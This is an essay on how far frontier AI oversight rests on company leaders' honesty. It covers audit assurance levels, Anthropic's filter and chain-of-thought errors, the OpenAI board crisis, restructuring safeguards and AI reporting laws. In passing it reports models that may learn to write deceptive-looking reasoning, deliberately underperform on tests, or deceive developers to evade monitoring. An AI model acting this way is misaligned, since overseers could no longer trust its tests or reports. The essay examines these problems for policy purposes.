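# Designing AI oversight so it does not depend on any leader's honesty

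## What would oversight look like if nobody's honesty were assumed?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They make many factual claims about their models, tests, safeguards and conduct, for example that a model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon, that a filter blocks dangerous requests, or that staff ran certain tests before a launch. They also make promises about their future conduct. AI oversight consists of the arrangements by which boards, governments, outside experts and the public try to find out whether the claims are true and whether the companies keep their promises. At present, most oversight relies at some point on the developer's word.

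The effort to change that goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and many co-authors. They asked how a developer could make "verifiable claims", statements that outsiders could test against evidence, and described ten institutional, software and hardware mechanisms that might help. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A paper released with the launch describes how such audits could work. Its scale of audit strength is the most careful attempt so far to specify how much a given check relies on honesty.

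### Where the claims appear, and why outsiders cannot check them

Developers publish most of their safety claims in three kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, according to a filing on the OECD's transparency site, uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Model documentation, often called a system card, gives the test results for a particular model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers attacks on the model by expert testers, a trial of how far it helps people with virology protocols, and notes on how the company made its key capability threshold measurable. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, that the risk from a developer's models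 is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for February 2026, splits its case on sabotage by AI models into numbered claims, including one about experience with earlier models and another about what alignment tests found before deployment.

An outsider can read all of this and confirm rather little of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. System cards often leave out the methods, and sometimes the name of the outside evaluator. Developers who do open up further usually do so under private contracts, and they have a large say in the timing, the scope and what anyone may publish. (There are exceptions: in early 2026 four developers gave their most capable internal models to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as it describes in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March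 2026)* (2026).)

Some of the secrecy has good reasons. A full account of a bioweapons test is partly a set of instructions, and a thief would want a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave misuse and commercial sensitivity as its grounds for redacting the public version, and it let METR read what it had redacted. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, but sending them through the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this problem. Customers cannot use some models at all. Anthropic has no current plans to release an internal system it calls Model 2, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

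### Four ways a claim can mislead

The first is honest error, since a safety claim can be wrong without anyone lying. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models to produce training feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody saw a warning. Anthropic's February risk report rated the danger "very low" and, as the company later wrote, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August the company corrected the rating to "low". It also searched the transcripts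 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical fault at Anthropic. The fault exposed about 8% of the company's models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) to the scoring that steers training. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing. The fault affected three models, and a separate, smaller error of the same kind also affected one of them.

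Selective silence is harder to detect, because every published sentence can be true. When Anthropic blacked out one whole incident in its August report, readers could at least see that something had been withheld, but they would have no sign of an incident the report left out entirely. Greg Casar, a US congressman, ran into this problem when he questioned Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists questions that, he says, the company's August 24 reply failed to answer fully. One was which models and what period the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed covered, and whether the three incidents it had reported were the only ones. Readers need those answers to judge what a count of three incidents means, since that depends on where Anthropic looked.

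The August report contains a lot of unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) goes through a list that includes unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Disclosing this much is some evidence of good faith, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

A deliberate falsehood looks much like an honest error from outside, but a liar expects the check and prepares for it by making the records agree with the story. Nothing in the Anthropic cases above points to deliberate falsehood, and the company disclosed the errors itself.

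A company can also change a promise that was true when it was made. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to build them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's position is that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who remembers only that Anthropic has a threshold and is under it would be misled, even though neither version is false.

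Verification, or checking whether a specific claim is true, works best against honest error, because a second team can rerun the test. The checker still has to look in the right place, and an auditor assigned only to the public product would have missed the contractor platforms. To catch omissions, a checker needs evidence of what exists as well as what the company chose to show. One proposed source is compute accounting, which compares all the computing power a developer has with the uses it declares. To catch a lie, the checker needs evidence that the liar hasn't handled. Fact-checking does almost nothing against a changed promise. A checker can keep dated copies and show that the wording changed, but it takes a contract, a law or a public outcry to impose consequences for the change.

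### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Four questions mostly determine whose honesty an oversight mechanism depends on: who controls the evidence, who chooses the checker, who can block publication, and what happens if the claim turns out to be false. If the chief executive holds the first three powers and a false claim has few consequences, the mechanism is only as reliable as the chief executive's word.

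An experiment in Anthropic's August report is a good test case. Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Few human auditors have had access like that. The review, which took 24 minutes, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the blacked-out incident. The arrangement does badly on the other questions, because Anthropic held the evidence, had built the checker, and decided whether anyone would read the result. Anthropic did publish the criticisms and called them fair, but it conceded that two of them deserved fuller treatment and issued the report without it. A less scrupulous company could have run the same review and deleted it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within its governance,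 can demand an outside audit of these reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade third-party audits (checks by an outside body with access to non-public information) on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They draw on financial auditing, which distinguishes error from fraud, and on arms control, which involves verifying a party that may be cheating. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

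| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API (a remote software interface), chains of thought, safety filters on or off, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also more detailed model outputs, samples of logs, computing records, internal safety arguments, decision records, staff across departments | $1 million or more |
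| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Also the models' internals, continuous monitoring, and any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They give a single figure for the top two levels, which looks low for AAL-4 because the plan includes several separate audit teams and destructive hardware testing.

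An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on representations, which are formal statements by company staff that the auditor accepts as evidence without checking them. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor will miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model, undisclosed systems and training runs, and any intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at this level take the company's statements "largely at face value". They count a METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

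At AAL-2 the auditors draw conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, compare written policy with what staff describe in interviews, and confirm that the model under examination is the one in use. These checks are enough to expose negligence and cherry-picked results, but they do not cover hidden training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, or anything the auditors did not sample. AAL-2 explicitly assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

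An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if the compute accounting is good enough. Someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditors. Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties, or chips compromised before delivery could still defeat the auditors. The audit depends on the monitoring working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a party sceptical enough to think the company would exploit any opening would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

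Only AAL-4 is designed on the expectation of deceit. Several independently selected teams work with no shared dependencies, inspectors arrive unannounced, and employees can earn bounties for reporting unaccounted computing power. Part of the evidence comes from hardware attestation, a statement signed by a chip about which software or model it is running. The standard is "treaty-grade", and one intended use is checking an agreement between the United States and China. Even this level, the highest on the scale, requires some trust, because the auditors could miss an evasion technique nobody has thought of or an unknown flaw in a long-used cryptographic algorithm. But AAL-4 spreads that trust so widely that no single person, including the company's leader, can defeat the check by lying.

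This kind of oversight did not exist when its designers described it. They judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible, and recommended AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought that if significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but marked both dates "uncertain". No revised estimate seems to have followed.

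One of the missing parts has since been tested. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial on a Gemini model in which the outside testers could not see Google's weights and Google could not see their questions. The paper assigns the trial no assurance level. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and the testers could not inspect all of the code. The trial made real progress on confidentiality but did rather less to address the problem of a dishonest host.

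The higher levels cost more, take up more staff time and expose more secrets to more people, and Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels where the risks are milder. The Anthropic cases also give some support to the lower levels, since honest mistakes caused the damage and an auditor can find a mistake without suspecting anyone. But AAL-1 covers only one system, and the missing filters were elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

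### One sentence, taken apart

Suppose a developer announces, "We tested this model before release and it was below our danger threshold." That statement contains at least six claims, and a dishonest person needs to lie about only one of them.

1. The model in the test is the model on sale. Developers keep many checkpoints, saved copies of a model's weights from partway through training, and a product's behaviour also depends on its filters, tools and standing instructions. A manager could send the testers an earlier checkpoint, or the right one with filters that some customers never get. An AAL-2 auditor checks the match. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly has the company's word for it.

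2. The testers really tried. A few attempts, clumsy prompts and no tools will produce a low score and a perfectly truthful log. There is an innocent version of this failure too, in which the model itself underperforms on purpose and the developer reports the result in good faith.

3. The tests came before release. Someone could backdate a log, but it is easier to choose a convenient meaning of "release". Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests in August, and the company had no plans to ship it. A rule that applies only at release never binds a model that stays inside the building.

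4. The published results are all the results. A developer could run a test five times and report the lowest score, or drop the test that went badly. Rerunning the published test would then confirm the published number. An AAL-2 auditor may catch this in the records, though a test that appears in none of the records would probably survive until someone accounted for the computing power.

5. The score fell below the line. Lenient grading would do it, or throwing out awkward runs as technical failures. An outsider can regrade the raw transcripts, provided they are genuine. The test may also have worn out. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", a passage Axios quotes. A score on a test like that tells a reader very little, however honestly the developer reports it.

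6. The line is where it was before the results came in. Here nobody has to falsify anything, since the developer writes the threshold and also decides how to measure it. One remedy is to publish a cryptographic commitment in advance, a short code that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Anyone who later sees the threshold and the test plan can then tell whether they changed.

Most readers will add a seventh link, that a model below the threshold is safe enough. That is a judgement, and honest experts can disagree about it after reading the same pages. METR's evaluators wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that, on the evidence in Anthropic's original February report alone, they would "likely disagree" that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. They came to agree because of later evidence, including their own tests.

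The links also differ in how many people have to keep quiet. A leader probably needs engineers' help to swap a checkpoint or hide a bad result, and any of those engineers may disclose it. Changing the threshold requires only the people with authority over the safety framework, and they can do it in public.

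## Can a board check a chief executive who misleads it?

On paper, a board has more power over a chief executive than any auditor does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law a board can appoint a chief executive and dismiss him without proving misconduct. Each director can also inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and can ask a court to enforce that right. A director could use it to demand the raw logs of a safety test.

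Few directors work that way. Most have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year and read papers that management has prepared. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on what the company's officers report. That is sensible, since no board could re-check everything, but it means that boards rely mostly on what management tells them. The right to inspect doesn't help much with omissions either. A director has to suspect that a document exists before she can ask for it, and the person who fetches it usually works for the chief executive.

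A board can therefore have the power to remove a dishonest leader but very little evidence to justify doing so. OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but the decision was reversed in less than a week.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, rather than to shareholders. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their public statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

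The statement gave no examples, but Toner supplied some in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Shivon Zilis, another former director, later testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis, who works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, was testifying in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. OpenAI has described the fund's ownership as a temporary arrangement in which Altman had no financial interest. Bret Taylor, who became chairman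 after the crisis, responded to Toner's account by citing an outside review the new board had commissioned.

Two of Toner's three examples are omissions. A director can catch a false statement by comparing it with a document, but has no similar record of what was left out.

The board learned as much as it did because an executive bypassed the chief executive. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the decision began when Sutskever confided his own concerns. She attributed it to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight, rather than to any single cause. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written the directors a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected the testimony depicting him as dishonest.

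Soon after the dismissal, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and other investors were considering suing the board, according to a Reuters report from that week. Press reports also described a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, so many employees had money at stake. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the company had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

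The executives who had complained about Altman did not sustain their opposition either. Sutskever signed the letter calling for his return and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, according to the Khaleej Times.

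On November 21 the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat.

People with a financial interest in Altman's return may have overridden directors who were doing their job, or the staff may have reacted reasonably to a board that had fired a popular leader and wouldn't say why. The public evidence fits either reading, and both probably contain some truth. On either reading, the board had the legal authority and the votes to remove him, but the directors had no evidence they were willing to show, and the staff of the company they were supposed to protect could leave.

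### The WilmerHale review

The new board still had to assess the old board's accusation. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. On December 8 a special committee of the board hired WilmerHale to review the events that led to the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors.

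OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old directors had broken down, and that their decision to remove him did not stem from worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

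This leaves open whether Altman had in fact been less than candid. According to the summary, the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", which means only that the directors gave their real reasons. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't settle the question either, since plenty of bad conduct would leave a board free to choose. The finding about product safety did little to rebut the directors, because Toner had already told the Journal that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) quotes her and McCauley's joint response to the review, in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

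The lawyers' review never produced a written report, according to New Yorker reporting relayed by Tech Brew. Two years earlier, OODA Loop (2024) had assumed that a report existed, writing that the lawyers had submitted it and that OpenAI had not published it. The New Yorker's account is press reporting, and no court has made a finding on it, but it fits OpenAI's own summary, which mentions several briefings to the special committee and no document.

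Companies often have ordinary reasons for keeping such findings oral, mainly that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a written report. But anyone who now wants to check the summary can compare it only with the lawyers' notes and the committee's memory.

The review did well on access to evidence but worse on the choice of checker and on control over publication. Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the original dispute, which counts in their favour. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning report would have undone that deal. The committee that hired the lawyers also controlled what the public would learn.

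### How Murati checked what Altman told her

A simpler check had worked inside the company when Murati compared Altman's account of a decision with that of Jason Kwon, the general counsel. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. In a recorded deposition, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that lawyers asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth and she answered "no".

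Murati gave this account under oath, but no court has ruled on whether it is right. The jury threw out Musk's lawsuit because he had waited too long to sue. According to DW, Altman answered "I do not think so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination". According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. People can also easily garble legal advice when they pass it on, so a mismatch between two accounts is a reason to look further but doesn't by itself show that anyone meant to deceive.

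Still, the mismatch came to light because Altman's claim, as Murati recalls it, was about what somebody else had decided, so another person knew whether it was true. Murati was senior enough to ask that person, and he gave her a straight answer. The same method would work on claims such as "the testers signed this off" or "security has approved it". It would do little against a claim about the chief executive's own intentions, or about a meeting that only he attended.

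A director could have made the same phone call if she had known there was anything to ask about. A board can avoid relying on luck by requiring the general counsel and the head of safety to send it every exemption from review in writing, without going through the chief executive. A false "legal cleared it" would then contradict a record the directors already had. However, the general counsel may owe his job to the chief executive he would be contradicting. Nothing in Murati's account suggests that this affected Kwon, but a board would have less reason to worry about it if it set the general counsel's pay and could block his dismissal.

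### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to it. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, in this case "all of humanity", and California's supervises charitable assets held in that state. In October 2025, after about a year of review, both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

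The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out how the OpenAI Foundation controls the company. The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release. It can do so even when the model is below the company's risk thresholds, which matters because the company writes them.

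Zico Kolter chairs the committee and may not sit on the company's board. He can attend all the board's meetings as an observer, and he receives whatever the directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get. This is better than having to ask for information, but Kolter still won't receive anything that management leaves out of the directors' papers.

The attorneys general have a similar problem. The California attorney general's agreement not to object rests "expressly and solely" on information and representations that OpenAI "has asserted to be true and accurate in all material respects". "Representation" means nearly the same here as in an audit. A false statement would have consequences, because the agreement depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts, and the attorney general reserved all his rights. But somebody would have to discover the falsehood first.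 The memorandum provides for meetings every quarter with senior company staff and twice a year with members of a Foundation committee. It also lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control. It does not provide for experts to test a model or go through safety records.

The two boards also overlap, and Taylor chairs both. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the remedy, which gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. OpenAI met the deadline in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from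 2017 to 2021 and has since worked on AI evaluation for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan and singles out the power to halt a release as the most important gain. These critics' main worry is that directors who serve on both boards have to supervise themselves. If those directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's right to appoint and remove them is no check on it. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, so investors could remove directors they think take the mission too seriously. The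 Foundation held 26% of the shares at the restructuring, which makes such a vote hard to win. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, though the way it ended rather supports Weissman's point. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the arrangement after a year, found that two of the Foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board, and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Two bank executives joined both boards in July 2026.

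OpenAI maintains that the structure does what the attorneys general wanted. In a letter to California's attorney general during the negotiations, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". The OpenAI Foundation credits the two offices with strengthening the framework, and calls Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". His appointment is decent evidence for this, since a company that wanted a quiet director would probably have looked elsewhere. Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board learn far more about the business than a separate group of charity trustees would. But the nine directors with loyalties to both the company and the foundation can outvote the two who serve only the foundation.

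### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, addresses the same problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the design, the company picked the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares whose only real use is to elect and remove directors, at first one and eventually a majority of the board. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Christiano, one of the original trustees, left in 2024 to work for the government.

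This arrangement avoids OpenAI's overlap because most of the people who choose the directors are not directors themselves. But it also leaves the trustees further from the company. They learn about it from management, either directly or through the directors the Trust has elected. The Trust can demand an outside audit, which is one way to get information that doesn't come through management, but as of August 2026 it had not done so.

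A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, which most changes otherwise require. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure, which is a fair reason to have one. Its 2023 description did not give the size of the supermajority, so outsiders couldn't tell how many investors would have to agree before the Trust lost its powers.

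A stock listing would change who those stockholders are. Ortutay and O'Brien report that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all moving towards one by May 2026. While a company is private, founders, employees and a limited number of investors hold the votes, and many of them knew about the Trust when they bought in. Public shareholders may care about it much less. But a supermajority is harder to assemble from thousands of scattered holders, many of whom never vote, so the Trust could end up legally safer after a listing, though this depends heavily on whether founders or large funds hold extra votes. A listing would also mean that the share price could respond each day to what the Trust does. If its directors delayed a model and the shares fell by a fifth, every employee with stock would know what the decision had cost them. Anthropic's employees and investors might then be able to reverse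 the board's decision without a formal vote, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

Some companies have no comparable check. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls. Directors of such companies can ask questions, object or resign in public, and a resignation can be informative if they give their reasons, but they can't realistically remove the leader. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid such control because they didn't think anyone should have sole control of AI that surpasses humans, however good their intentions.

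### What independence would take

A board that suspects its chief executive is misleading it about safety needs a way to find out without asking him, and OpenAI's arrangements for this are still limited. Kolter's right to the board's papers should extend to the underlying deployment reviews, exemptions, and test results that didn't appear in a system card. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline gives the board its own source of information only if reports reach directors before they reach management.

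The safety committee also needs people to read all this material. *Not For Private Gain* calls it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees, and recommends giving the committee full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as something the California agreement already requires, but the agreement only requires the company to give the Foundation the services and employees it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides, so a determined committee could get a lot out of that clause. But borrowed employees would return to the company afterwards and depend on it for their pay, so the committee would do better to hire its own people. The Foundation can afford to do so, since its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. A moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit, at its estimated starting price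 of $1 million, would cost less than 0.001 per cent of that.

Surviving a revolt is harder. WilmerHale faulted the 2023 directors for acting without a full inquiry or advance notice, and that criticism is partly fair. But the directors had a reason to be quick, because a chief executive who learns of an inquiry can rally employees and investors against it. Permanent board staff would ease this problem, because they could collect evidence as part of their routine work without anyone having to announce an investigation. The directors would then have a written case ready on the day they acted, which they could show to executives who, like Murati, asked for an explanation.

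A board also benefits from having a milder power than dismissal, such as halting a single release. A halt costs money, but it doesn't threaten everybody's job, and it is hard to imagine 700 people resigning over a two-month delay. Of all the actions the 2025 agreement allows, this is probably the least likely to be reversed under pressure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the committee uses this power. Kolter told the Associated Press soon after the agreement that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

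If employees and investors forced the committee to back down, the attorneys general could still go to court. They don't need OpenAI's staff to stay or its investors to keep funding it, so a revolt would put much less pressure on them than it put on the directors in 2023. For now, though, they would be arguing from facts that OpenAI itself had supplied.

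## What do legal reporting duties add to a company's word?

The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it wanted their consent to a restructuring. Most developers never need that kind of consent, so California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require large developers to report on safety.

Without a reporting law, a developer that keeps quiet about an accident usually breaks no rule, and one that publishes a misleadingly positive safety report mainly risks embarrassment unless somebody can prove fraud. A reporting law makes that silence illegal and penalizes false statements, whether or not anyone lost money by believing them.

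How much a reporting duty changes a company's behaviour depends on the fine and the chance of detection. Suppose admitting a problem would delay a launch and cost $50 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep quiet even if it knew the state would find out. The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in annual turnover up to $600 million. At that maximum, admitting the problem becomes cheaper than hiding it once the chance of detection passes about 8 per cent. Real companies also worry about customers, lawsuits and their own staff, so California's fine probably deters more than this calculation suggests. But a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit is also estimated to start at $1 million, so a developer could pay less for breaking the law than for having its claims checked.

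The reporting duty may matter more inside the company. An engineer who wants to report an accident can cite a statute, and a manager who wants to hide it has to ask colleagues to break the law.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

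A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
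- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both honest and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not a defence. The reasonableness requirement could matter in cases like that of Anthropic's contractor platforms, which ran for a year without their bioweapons filters. Nothing suggests that the company doubted its "very low" risk rating in February, so a case against it would depend on whether a reasonable developer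 would have checked those platforms before giving that rating.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this word for word but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

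The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice fills in the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents, but it hasn't accepted the code's deadlines for doing so.

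Those deadlines depend on the harm, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

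| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
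| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

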